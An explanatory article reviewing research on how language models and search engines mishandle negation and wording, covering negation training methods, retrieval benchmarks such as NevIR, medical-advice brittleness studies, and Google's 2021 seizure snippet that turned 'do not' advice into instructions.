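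To test whether the correction was too weak, Yoon and colleagues strengthened it in 606 cases where Gemma 3 12B had repeated its answer. Blocking the information that five attention heads took from the identifying words only reduced repetition from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the response of the 256 neurons reduced it to 58.6%. A stronger correction can therefore fix many of these failures, but it fixed fewer than half in this test.

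The researchers also asked whether failures happen because the heads retrieve the original answer more strongly to begin with. They found no sign of this in any of the four models, and in the smallest Gemma, retrieval was weaker in the failures. The source of the extra support for confident answers is still unknown.

Models also fail when the answer they usually give to "not" questions is the one the question rules out. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not a capital is more likely to fail on "What is not the capital of France?" In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when it matched the one they usually give to "not" questions.

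In another 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues attribute errors with negation to a shortcut in the later layers that overrides a working negation mechanism. The two explanations are compatible, because a weak correction would be easier to override.

### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues propose a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which demands a bigger correction where the original answer is more confident. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before software turns the scores into probabilities. ALiT takes the change that "not" already makes to the logits and extends it:

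$$\widetilde{\mathrm{logit}}(\beta)=\mathrm{logit}(x)+\beta\,[\mathrm{logit}(x^{\mathrm{neg}})-\mathrm{logit}(x)],\qquad \beta\ge 1$$

Here x is the ordinary question, x^neg is the negated one, and β sets how far to extend the change. The method picks the smallest β at which another token leads the original answer by as much as the original answer used to lead.

In an invented example, "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the ordinary question, a lead of 4. On the negated question they score 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still wins. Each unit of β takes 2 from "Madrid" and adds 1 to "Paris". At β = 1.67, "Madrid" has 4.7 and "Paris" 8.7, which gives "Paris" the required lead of 4. Training then moves the model towards these scores, while a second term in the objective penalises any change to its answers to ordinary questions.

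The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA questions and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model a sample alternative for each question. Unlikelihood training only makes the original answer less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches the model to prefer a sample alternative to the original answer. The table gives results on the other five benchmarks. Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one in each category.

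| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The standard methods changed slightly more answers than ALiT, but unlikelihood training and DPO often produced replies that were not suitable answers. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to rely on a few stock replies, and on PopQA itself diversity dropped from 90.9% to 8.0%. ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four general benchmarks barely changed (78.0% before, 77.7% after).

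Some of the figures are hard to reconcile with this success. Yoon and colleagues split the cases by whether the original answer matched the model's top answer, and report that ALiT changed 40.2% of the matching answers and 67.1% of the others. The overall rate should lie between those two, but the reported rates are 85.0% and, on PopQA, 96.6%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. ALiT has also been tested only once, on a single 12-billion-parameter model, with training and test questions in the same unusual form.

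### What an odd question can measure

"What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of right answers, and hardly anyone would need one. A person who heard it would probably ask what the speaker meant. A model that replies "Madrid" may have failed to process "not", or it may have treated "not" as a mistake and answered the question the user probably meant to ask. The internal measurements show that "not" has some effect even when the model's answer stays the same, which is consistent with both explanations.

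The ulcer question differs from the study's questions, which were all open-ended, because it names two drugs and has a single right answer after negation. The researchers also dropped a variant that asked for an incorrect option. The 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would misread "not" in a patient's message.

Yoon and colleagues also do not state whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before answering. Their analysis of the open models looks at the last token of the prompt, which suggests that those models had to answer immediately. A model that could first write "Madrid is the capital, so I need another city" could use that text to avoid the excluded answer. The figures are best read as describing answers given without prior reasoning until someone repeats the test with reasoning switched on.

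### Why a sentence and its opposite look alike to a search engine

A search engine has to handle negation in both the query and the pages. Lexical retrieval gives very little weight to "not" because nearly every page contains it. Dense retrieval could in principle do better, but embeddings mostly capture a sentence's topic and words, and a sentence shares its topic and almost all its words with its negation.

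Training does little to teach a model to tell a statement from its negation. Contrastive training only has to separate related texts from unrelated ones, so getting the topic right is usually enough. MS MARCO, a collection of real searches that many systems train on, contains very little negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found negation in 9% to 32% of sentences in ordinary English texts.

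In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) compared the embeddings of passages that differ by a negation and found them nearly identical. An invented example shows how this can rank the wrong page first in search results. Each embedding in the example has three labelled numbers, whereas real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning.

| Text | Painkillers | Ulcers | Safe (+) or not (−) | Cosine similarity to the query |
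|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: painkillers that are not safe with an ulcer | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 | |
| Page A: painkillers that are safe with an ulcer | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.98 |
| Page B: why some painkillers are not safe, with more about ulcers | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.96 |

Page A ranks above page B even though it lists exactly the wrong drugs, because the difference in emphasis between painkillers and ulcers affects the ranking more than the sign of the small third number does.

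### Ranking two pages that disagree

Weller and colleagues built the NevIR benchmark to measure this fault. It has 2,556 pairs of passages, adapted from CondaQA, and each passage has a query that only it answers. In one pair, the first passage states that steel alloys replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", and the second states that they did so throughout the Americas. One query asks which countries did not replace nickel, and the other asks which did.

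A system scores a point only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. Random ranking succeeds a quarter of the time. A system that ignores negation ranks the same passage first both times, so it gets one query wrong and scores zero. A score well below 25% is therefore a sign that the system ignores negation rather than ranking at random.

In 2023 most systems fell below that line. The 2025 replication by van den Elsen and colleagues closely reproduced the old scores and added newer systems. The table shows the best score for each type of system.

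| Type of system | Tested in 2023 | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One embedding for each text | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| One embedding for each token | 19.7% | none |
| Cross-encoder, which processes query and passage together | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| Chat model that puts the passages in order | none | 77.3% |

A plain word-matching method scored 2%, but the test's design kept that score low. The people who wrote the queries could not use any word that appeared in only one of the two passages, so the method had almost no way to tell the passages apart. The human score of 100% comes from just three people and ten pairs.

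GritLM-7B, the best embedding model in 2025, was an exception, since OpenAI's larger embedding model of the time scored 22.6%. Among the chat models, GPT-4o scored 70.1% and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 77.3%. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain, but the result fits the idea that extra steps help with negation. Avoiding some of the remaining errors required more than understanding "not". For example, both models made errors on a pair in which the query asked about an officially organised event and the passages mentioned formal and informal exhibitions.

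A chat model is too slow and expensive to read a whole index, so it can only reorder a short list produced by a faster search. That list will often contain the right page, because the embeddings of opposite pages lie so close together that the fast search returns both. The later steps then have to choose between them.

Training on negation helps, but the improvement often doesn't carry over to other tests. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained four types of system on NevIR and tested them on ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Only the cross-encoder improved on ExcluIR. Training on negation can also make ordinary search worse. One embedding model's NevIR score rose from 11.1% to 50.1%, but the model became bad at matching names and returned pages about other well-known people. Stopping its training at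 a point that balanced the two tasks more than tripled its score on ordinary searches and lowered its NevIR score by about one point.

Newer work points both ways. According to *CORE* (2026), which covers searches across images and text, the usual training for systems that reorder results makes them much less sensitive to negation, and including negated examples restores most of the loss. *NSFL* (2026) describes a method that needs no retraining. It scores each page against the negated query and against the same query without the negation, then doubles the first score and subtracts the second:

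$$S_{\mathrm{new}}=2\,S(q_{\mathrm{negated}},d)-S(q_{\mathrm{plain}},d)$$

Like ALiT, this method enlarges a difference the model already encodes. In the invented example, the plain query "painkillers that are safe with an ulcer" has a similarity of 1.00 with page A and 0.94 with page B. The new scores are 0.96 for page A and 0.98 for page B, so the right page, B, now ranks first. The method raised scores on NevIR by 19 to 25 points. However, NevIR supplies both versions of every query, while a working search engine would have to generate the plain version itself.

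### Finding evidence against a claim

A medical search tool should also show a doctor the studies that contradict a claim, and those often contain phrases such as "no association". Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues at GE HealthCare describe such a tool in *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026). In their main comparison, a dense design scored 0.023 on finding contradictions and a lexical one scored 0.750.

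The measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each claim, it takes 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, or 0 if there is none, and averages over all claims:

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{r_q}$$

Q is the set of claims and r_q is the position of the first correct result for claim q. If the first correct result is at position 1 for one claim and position 4 for another, and a third claim has none, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.42. The contradiction test had 64 claims, so a system would score 0.023 if its first correct result was at position 1 for one claim and position 2 for another, and it found none for the other 62.

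The two designs differ in much more than the kind of search, as the full set of five shows.

| Design | MRR for supporting evidence | MRR for contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, no negation filter | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 and dense search combined, no filter | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Dense search with 25 negated queries and a scoring formula | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
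| BM25 with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The filter keeps only sentences that match one of 23 patterns common in clinical writing, such as "no evidence of". A language model then judges whether each remaining sentence contradicts the claim. With the filter, dense search did slightly better than BM25, a gap of about one claim out of 64. Without it, BM25 scored only 0.109. The filter accounted for most of the improvement, and the results do not show that lexical search finds contradictions better than dense search.

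Sahoo and colleagues give two explanations for the score of 0.023. In their summary, they attribute it to embeddings that cannot distinguish a claim from its negation, and in their conclusion, to a badly calibrated scoring formula. The second explanation is easier to see in their example. The claim links the protein ALDH1 to better outcomes in breast cancer, but the study found that it is associated with a poor prognosis. A language model compared the claim and the finding in both directions, giving a 99% probability of contradiction in one and 0% in the other. The formula averaged these to about 50% and then subtracted a penalty, so the system found the right study but gave it a lower score.

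The researchers chose BM25 with the filter because it scored slightly better overall and because a dense index of 30 million articles would need far more memory. Both reasons are sound, but the 0.750, measured on 5,183 abstracts, did not hold on the larger collection. In an official evaluation on the full PubMed database, human assessors accepted 5% of the contradicting articles that the system proposed. Five of the seven other systems scored lower, including three for which the assessors accepted no contradicting articles.

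A filter for negating phrases also misses contradictions that contain no such phrase, or have it in another sentence. In Google's 2021 seizure snippet, the words "do not" were in a heading above the list, so such a filter would have detected nothing in the copied items.

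## How the wording of a patient's message changes medical advice

People who describe a symptom to a chatbot often want to know whether to stay at home or see a doctor. Typos and stray spaces should not change that advice. *The Medium is the Message* tested whether they do, in a June 2025 study by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, mainly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### One message in several versions

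The researchers used two sets of messages. OncQA pairs questions from cancer patients with short medical histories generated by GPT-4. The other set contains posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their health. After the researchers excluded cases involving conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, 61 OncQA cases and 147 Reddit posts remained.

One OncQA patient is a 51-year-old woman who began immunotherapy for melanoma a month ago. She reports a rash and asks whether the treatment is causing it.

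| Edit | How her message begins |
|---|---|
| None | I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the past few days. |
| Typos | I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the pastV feWw days. |
| Uncertain language | I think I've developed a rash on my arms and legs … |
| Colourful language | Oh god, I've developed a rash on my arms and legs … |

Other edits turned full stops into exclamation marks, put everything in capitals or lower case, or inserted spaces and line breaks at random. Another edit swapped the patient's gender, and one removed any mention of it.

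Two of the printed examples contain mistakes. The version with extra spaces has the word "male" twice in the middle of this woman's message, and the version meant to omit gender lists her as male. These may be printing errors, but if the tested messages had the same mistakes, both edits gave the models false information.

GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med each replied to every version three times. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Llama-3-8B then extracted three decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage the condition at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a resource such as a lab test. Clinicians' answers served as the answer key and covered 80% of OncQA and 60% of the Reddit posts.

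### How often the advice changed

Gourabathina and colleagues measured how often advice changed when they repeated the original message, and subtracted that rate from the rate for altered messages. The table shows the difference for the question about managing at home, in percentage points averaged over models and both sets of messages.

| Edit | Changed in either direction | Changed towards home care | Wrongly changed towards home care |
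|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only cases with a clinician's answer, so it can exceed the one before it. The paper gives averages of 7.3, 4.6 and 4.1 for the three columns, although the nine rows average 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6. Advice about clinic visits and tests changed less, by about 3 points each.

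MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported that all nine edits increased advice to manage at home by 7 to 9 percent, but that range combines changes in both directions. If the first two columns are shares of the same cases, the average edit moved the advice towards home care in about 4% of cases and away from it in another 4%. The study is therefore good evidence that advice became less stable, but weaker evidence that more patients overall would be told they can stay at home. MIT News also says that typos pushed patients away from care, but the increase for typos was 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

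Changes that cancel each other out would also explain why overall accuracy on these questions stayed the same. The errors can still cause harm, because wrongly telling someone to stay at home is usually more dangerous than recommending an unnecessary appointment.

The researchers repeated the test at temperature zero to rule out random sampling as a cause, but the results are hard to interpret. They assume in the text that unedited messages produced no changes, but their table lists a change rate of 24.0% for unedited messages and 24.8% for messages with typos.

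### Edits that a doctor might take into account

Some of these edits change more than the wording. A doctor could reasonably respond differently to a patient who only thinks she has a rash, or to one who sounds frightened. Gender is a borderline case. The researchers removed conditions tied to one sex, but many others, including heart disease and autoimmune disease, differ between men and women.

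Typos, spaces, exclamation marks and changes of case don't change the medical facts, so they give the clearest evidence of brittleness. They changed advice about home care by an average of 6.3 points, compared with 11.4 for the two changes of tone. However, the typos were harsher than ordinary ones because the program inserted or replaced random letters at 3% of positions. The multilingual typing tests showed that random errors do more harm than realistic ones.

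### Differences between women and men

Under most edits, the models changed their advice about clinic visits more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly withdrew a recommendation that women see a clinician. Under several edits, they changed their advice about home care more often for men, but they were more likely to wrongly advise women to manage alone.

The most quoted figure is that the models made about 7% more errors for women. In the paper, this figure is for messages with extra spaces added, but MIT News reports it without mentioning the spaces. The paper's printed example of this edit has the word "male" in a woman's message.

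The men and women in these collections also had different illnesses. If more of the women had borderline conditions, the advice they received would change more easily even if the models ignored gender. The gender-swap edit avoids this problem by keeping the illness the same, but its published average combines male-to-female and female-to-male swaps.

The researchers also removed gender from the messages and asked each model to guess it. They found similar gaps between the patients each model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. The most accurate model guessed correctly only 55% of the time. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the OncQA patients it guessed were women. The gender it guessed may have affected its advice, or it may have tended to guess "male" when a case looked urgent.

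### Diagnosis in conversation

Another part of the study used 1,333 case descriptions from medical exams and dermatology. Two copies of GPT-4, one playing the patient and the other the doctor, turned each case into a conversation, and the four models had to name the disease. The edits lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in these conversations and by 7.5 points on the original descriptions. These drops are nearly equal, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. The effect did vary by task, because the edits lowered accuracy at naming a disease but left overall accuracy at choosing the level of care about the same.

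### Whether human readers change their decisions too

MIT News reported that follow-up work found these changes do not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models directly, but its results don't support such a broad claim. Its human readers were 36 medical students, and the study measured consistency, not accuracy. It also didn't test typos or extra spaces.

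Three students and four models answered the same three questions about each of 800 texts, which included originals, versions with gender or tone changed, and versions that GPT-4 had turned into conversations or summaries. To compare stability after changes of gender and tone, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original predicts the answer to the edited version:

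$$\mathrm{MI}=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here a and b are the yes-or-no answers to the original and edited messages. The students scored higher on nearly every comparison, and the paper concludes that gender and tone affected them less.

Mutual information can make constant answers look unstable. If a model recommends home care for half the patients and changes 10% of its decisions after an edit, it scores about 0.53 bits. A model that never recommends home care, before or after the edit, scores 0, the lowest possible value, even though its answers never change. The models in the study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests or referrals, so their low scores are poor evidence of instability.

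Another result suggests that colourful language strongly affected the students. The majority of students and the majority of models agreed about home care in 38% of cases on the original OncQA messages and 94% on the colourful versions. Most models hardly ever recommended home care for these patients, so the increase probably came mostly from students who stopped recommending it.

The students may have had good reason. In one message, a cancer patient who nearly fainted asks what she can do to feel better. In the colourful version, she also asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the uncertain version, she no longer seems sure that she nearly fainted, and she suggests low blood pressure as a cause. The tone edits also lengthened OncQA texts from an average of 108 words to about 160, a far larger increase than in the earlier study.

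Students changed their decisions most when GPT-4 had rewritten the case. When they read its summaries, they recommended home care over 30% more often and allocated about 20% fewer resources, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. Some rewrites left out or added facts. In a case about an itchy rash, the version written as a conversation left out that the patient was a 45-year-old man and added that he had no known allergies.

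No student saw two versions of the same case, so these comparisons also include disagreement between students, which was considerable. This makes the students' answers look less stable than they were.

### Practising physicians and newer models

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, instead of students. They tested five newer models from 2024 and 2025 on 6,232 texts, with gentler changes of tone and the same two changes of gender. They treated the majority view of three physicians on the original text as the right answer.

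The table shows accuracy on the original texts and the average change after an edit. The second column covers only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same.

| Reader | Accuracy on originals | Change after edits, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
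| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

The physicians' steadiness in the last column follows largely from how the researchers chose the cases, so it can't show that physicians are steadier in general. The models' losses are more informative because they occurred where an edit gave most physicians no reason to change their recommendation. DeepSeek's figure is uncertain because its results for the three separate questions average −10.9 instead.

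Across all cases, colourful language lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points and Qwen's by 16. GPT-4o had matched the physicians on the original texts, so testing only on those texts would not have revealed the problem. MedGemma, Google's medical model, was the most consistent but the least accurate.

The errors differed in direction from those in the earlier study. Most of these models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and edits often made this worse. The difference between the studies may be partly because the models in the 2025 study wrote free replies, while these had to answer yes or no to each question. The newer study didn't test typos, spaces, capitals or exclamation marks, so it doesn't show whether the cleanest results from 2025 hold for newer models.

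### Instructions, option order and shortened evidence

The developer's part of the prompt also affects the advice. *The MedPerturb Dataset* tests this in an appendix by asking models the three questions together instead of separately, at temperature zero. Between 11% and 21% of the recommendations changed, depending on the model and the question. These changes are at least as large as those from many edits to patients' messages, though the paper describes the outputs as largely similar.

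*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested how prompt wording affects two sizes of MedGemma, using exam questions rather than patients' messages. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, answered 47.6% of 4,183 multiple-choice questions correctly when asked directly. Telling it to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, lowered this to 41.9%. The instruction made 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right, so the result changed on 30% of the questions even though accuracy fell by less than 6 points. Including three solved examples in the prompt lowered accuracy further, to 35.7%.

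Some of the model's reasoning began correctly but led to a wrong answer. In a question about organophosphate poisoning, it identified the poison and the antidote, atropine, then chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse. Scoring may explain some of the other losses. The study capped replies at 256 tokens and counted any reply without a readable answer as wrong. When it instead used the option letter with the highest probability as the answer, the smaller model scored 51.8%.

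Reordering the four options changed the model's answer 59.1% of the time on average and lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 points. In one example, the model answered "B" before and after the shuffle, although B now stood for a different artery. Option order also matters in general benchmarks, but this effect is unusually large. Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on it, because answers to 1,000 questions in four orderings averaged 45.1% accuracy and were the same 70% of the time.

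The third test was to answer research questions from the abstracts of medical papers. The smaller model scored 45.8% with the full abstract and 34.5% with no abstract. It scored 44.5% with one half of the abstract and 13.8% with the other, but the paper contradicts itself about which half was which. The discussion section claims that the opening is essential and recommends cutting text from the end, but the methods section describes the better-scoring version as the final half.

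The methods section is more plausible, because results and conclusions usually come last. The model scored 41.9% when it received only those sentences and 28.9% when it received only the background. A developer who followed the paper's advice might therefore delete the most useful part of the evidence. The 13.8% score is also well below the one in three expected from guessing between yes, no and maybe, perhaps because the model answered "maybe" too often or gave unreadable replies.

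Medical training evidently did not make MedGemma robust to these changes. *CLINIC (2025)*, a multilingual health benchmark, also found medical models less consistent than GPT-4o-mini and large general-purpose models.

### From advice to a patient's decision

Changed advice harms a patient only if the patient acts on it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied how people use advice to make medical decisions, in a randomised trial at Oxford. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

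When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%. The control group did better than these participants at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing the level of care.

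Much of this gap came from missing information rather than brittleness. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Omitting a symptom changes the question itself, so a different answer in that case is not a sign of brittleness.

One pair of conversations looks more like brittleness. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One reply advised lying down in a dark room, which would be dangerous for a patient with a real haemorrhage, and the other advised seeking emergency care. Bean and colleagues call this an extreme case. Since each person sent their message only once, the difference could come from the wording or from random sampling.

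Participants also often failed to use good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. The 4 points of wrong advice in the 2025 study therefore can't be used to estimate how many patients would be injured. Some people would ignore the advice, and others would call a doctor when their symptoms got worse.

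Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real participants in this kind of trial. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores across scenarios did not predict those of real people. The conversations in *The Medium is the Message* also used simulated patients. Even the Oxford participants were not ill, and they used models from 2024. None of these studies followed real patients after they received the advice, which would be necessary to measure harm.

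## How Google Search turned "do not" advice on seizures into instructions

In October 2021, someone searched Google for "had a seizure now what?" and got a featured snippet from University of Utah Health's website. The source page listed four actions under a "do not" heading. Google copied the actions without the heading, so the snippet looked like a list of things to do.

*NevIR*, by Weller and colleagues, includes a screenshot of the snippet. *First Aid for Seizures*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists all four actions among those to avoid.

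| Text of the snippet | Why the CDC advises against it |
|---|---|
| "Hold the person down or try to stop their movements." | It could injure the person or the helper. |
| "Put something in the person's mouth (this can cause tooth or jaw injuries)" | It can hurt the teeth or jaw. |
| "Administer CPR or other mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure." | People usually start breathing again on their own afterwards. |
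| "Give the person food or water until they are alert again." | The person could choke. |

The university's advice was therefore standard, and became dangerous only when Google copied it. The snippet also left out all the steps that help. The CDC advises turning the person gently on their side, clearing the space around them and calling 911 if the seizure lasts more than five minutes.

The list would have been a poor answer even with its heading. "Had a seizure" suggests that the seizure is over and that the person asking may be the one who had it, but the list is for bystanders, and most of it applies during a seizure. Someone who has just had a first seizure needs different advice, and the CDC recommends calling 911 in that case.

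People tend to believe what they read in a snippet. *Is googling risky?* (2023) cites an experiment by Bink and colleagues in which incorrect snippets lowered the accuracy of people's answers by about 30%. Google's voice assistant sometimes reads snippets aloud and names the source first, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Has Picked an Answer for You*. Someone helping a patient could therefore hear a hospital's name followed by four harmful instructions, without seeing that the hospital's page warns against them.

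### From a search to a snippet

Google does not disclose exactly how it makes snippets, but its public statements and the finished snippets make the main steps fairly clear.

1. The software interprets the query. According to Google's help page, it shows a snippet when it judges that "specific passages" on relevant pages can answer the question.
2. It finds and ranks pages. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of Search, told Search Engine Roundtable that snippets come from the top results.
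3. It chooses a passage from one of those pages.
4. It copies the passage, often a short paragraph, a list or a table.
5. It displays the copy in a box, with the page's title and a link.

In the seizure case, the second step found a reliable page on the right subject. The error came later, when the software chose and copied the passage. An invented page shows how this can happen.

```
Helping someone during a seizure

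Do:
  - Turn the person gently on their side
  - Time the seizure

Do not:
  - Hold the person down
  - Put anything in their mouth
```

A reader sees "Do not" and the two items below it as one unit, but they are usually separate blocks in the page's HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display the page.

```
<h3>Do not:</h3>
<ul>
  <li>Hold the person down</li>
  <li>Put anything in their mouth</li>
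</ul>
```

The heading ends before the list begins. A program that copies everything between the two "ul" markers gets the whole list and none of the heading. If it then adds the page's title, the result is this:

```
Helping someone during a seizure
  - Hold the person down
  - Put anything in their mouth
```

The snippet copies every word accurately, but its meaning is the opposite of what the page's writer intended. Most lists keep their meaning without their headings. The steps of a recipe still make sense under the recipe's title, and so would the "Do" list on the invented page. A program could therefore drop headings for years and produce good snippets nearly every time.

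Writers can guard against the error by repeating the negation in each list item, as the CDC does. University of Utah Health's current page, *How to Recognize the Signs of an Epileptic Seizure*, also has "Do not put anything in the person's mouth" as a full item. Its title differs from the one in the screenshot, so it's unclear whether the university rewrote the original page. Site owners can also mark part of a page with data-nosnippet, which stops Google from using that part in snippets. Few writers would expect a correct warning to need this, but a hospital could use it on a list of things to avoid.

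### Two explanations for the missing "not"

Google's snippet left out the "do not" that was on the source page. The query, "had a seizure now what?", contained no negation, so the error was not a search engine misreading a negated question.

Weller and colleagues blame the snippet on a "failure to catch the negation in the article". The article did contain the negation, but their wording suggests that a language model processed the words "do not" and ignored their meaning. Alternatively, an extraction step may have dropped the heading, regardless of how any model interpreted it.

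Copying too little text was an essential part of the failure, but misinterpreting "not" may or may not have been. If the software had copied the heading along with the list, the snippet would have begun with "Do not", and people would have read it correctly even if Google's models could not process "not" at all. A model that interpreted the whole page perfectly would not have made the snippet any less dangerous if a later program still copied only the list.

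Snippets have also lost their context where no negation was involved, which a model's difficulty with "not" cannot explain. In August 2022, Gizmodo reported that a search for "can I remove a tick with my teeth?" brought up CDC advice to "pull upward with steady, even pressure". The CDC meant pulling with a tool such as tweezers.

Google's software could also attach the wrong heading to a snippet. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Featured Snippets Go Wrong, Consider Using data-nosnippet* (2023) describes a smaller mistake, in which the software took the word "Advertisement" from a page and used it as the header of a snippet that was not a paid advertisement.

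The first explanation still has some merit. A system that understood the page should not have chosen a list of prohibited actions for someone asking what to do. Even without the heading, a model that judged the finished snippet could have noticed two signs that the items were prohibitions. One item included a warning about "tooth or jaw injuries", which would be odd in a recommendation, and "Give the person food or water until they are alert again" makes little sense unless "do not" comes first. Embeddings would have helped little in choosing the passage, since they barely distinguish a statement from its negation.

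Most likely, the software copied too little and no later check caught the error. This is an inference, because Google appears never to have published the cause.

#### The language models in use at the time

Google announced in October 2019 that it was using BERT, a language model it had released the year before, for both ranking and featured snippets. BERT could therefore have helped choose the seizure passage two years later. The announcement did not explain exactly what BERT did at each step, and Google's help page on snippets mentions only "automated systems".

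A newer model, MUM (Multitask Unified Model), probably did not contribute to the error. When Google added MUM to snippets in August 2022, Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM* noted that Google had so far used it for only a few Search tasks, such as recognising the names of COVID vaccines.

Neither model wrote the snippet's words, so it would be wrong to describe the 2021 case as a chatbot giving bad advice.

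The case is also weak evidence of brittleness because the screenshot records a single search. A good test would have been to also search for "what should you not do during a seizure?", for which the same four items would be a correct answer. If Google had shown the same list for both searches, it would have failed a directional test.

### What Google changed in 2022

In August 2022, Google announced two changes to featured snippets. The first was a consensus check on callouts, the words that appear in larger type above some snippets. Google's MUM model checks whether other high-quality sources agree with a callout, even if they use different words. Google's example was a search for how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, where the right callout is "8 and ⅓ minutes". Robertson reported in *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*, for *The Verge*, that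 an earlier snippet had highlighted the distance from Pluto instead.

The second change dealt with questions that assume something false. A search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln had produced a snippet with the real date of Lincoln's assassination. Google trained its systems to recognise such questions and show no snippet, and claimed that this reduced the number of snippets in these cases by 40%. It did not give the original number of snippets, but said such questions were "not very common".

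Robertson also reported Nayak's view of the seizure snippet. Nayak acknowledged that neither change would help with that kind of error. He said that preventing it meant making sure that Google's algorithms "appropriately extract enough of the context", and that the company was still working on improvements. This is the closest thing to an official diagnosis, and it supports the second explanation, but it was a remark to reporters and not the result of a published investigation.

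Neither change would have worked here. The seizure question did not assume anything false, so the second change did not apply. The consensus check covered callouts, but the dangerous text was in the list below. Extending the check to lists might not have been enough, because reliable pages on seizures often mention holding the person down and putting things in their mouth, nearly always after "don't". A comparison that mostly matched topics and words could have counted these pages as agreeing with the snippet.

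Google's current policy says that snippets on medical and other public interest topics should not contradict expert consensus. The seizure snippet contradicted that consensus, but its source page did not, so checking the page's reliability would not have caught the error. The check has to cover the text that people will see. When a snippet that breaks the rules gets through, Google removes it but leaves the page in the ordinary results, according to Google's *How we keep Search relevant and useful*. Google relies partly on users to report such snippets, which does little to help people who see one before it is reported.

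### Google's other answers about first aid

*Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid* (Birkun and Gautam, 2023), a peer-reviewed study, tested whether Google's short answers gave good advice in emergencies more generally. Birkun and Gautam ran ten searches between 28 December 2022 and 9 January 2023, a few months after Google's changes. They combined "what to do" and "how to help" with five emergencies: bleeding, chest pain, choking, not breathing and seizure. They set the search region to the United Kingdom and used private browsing so that earlier searches would not affect the results.

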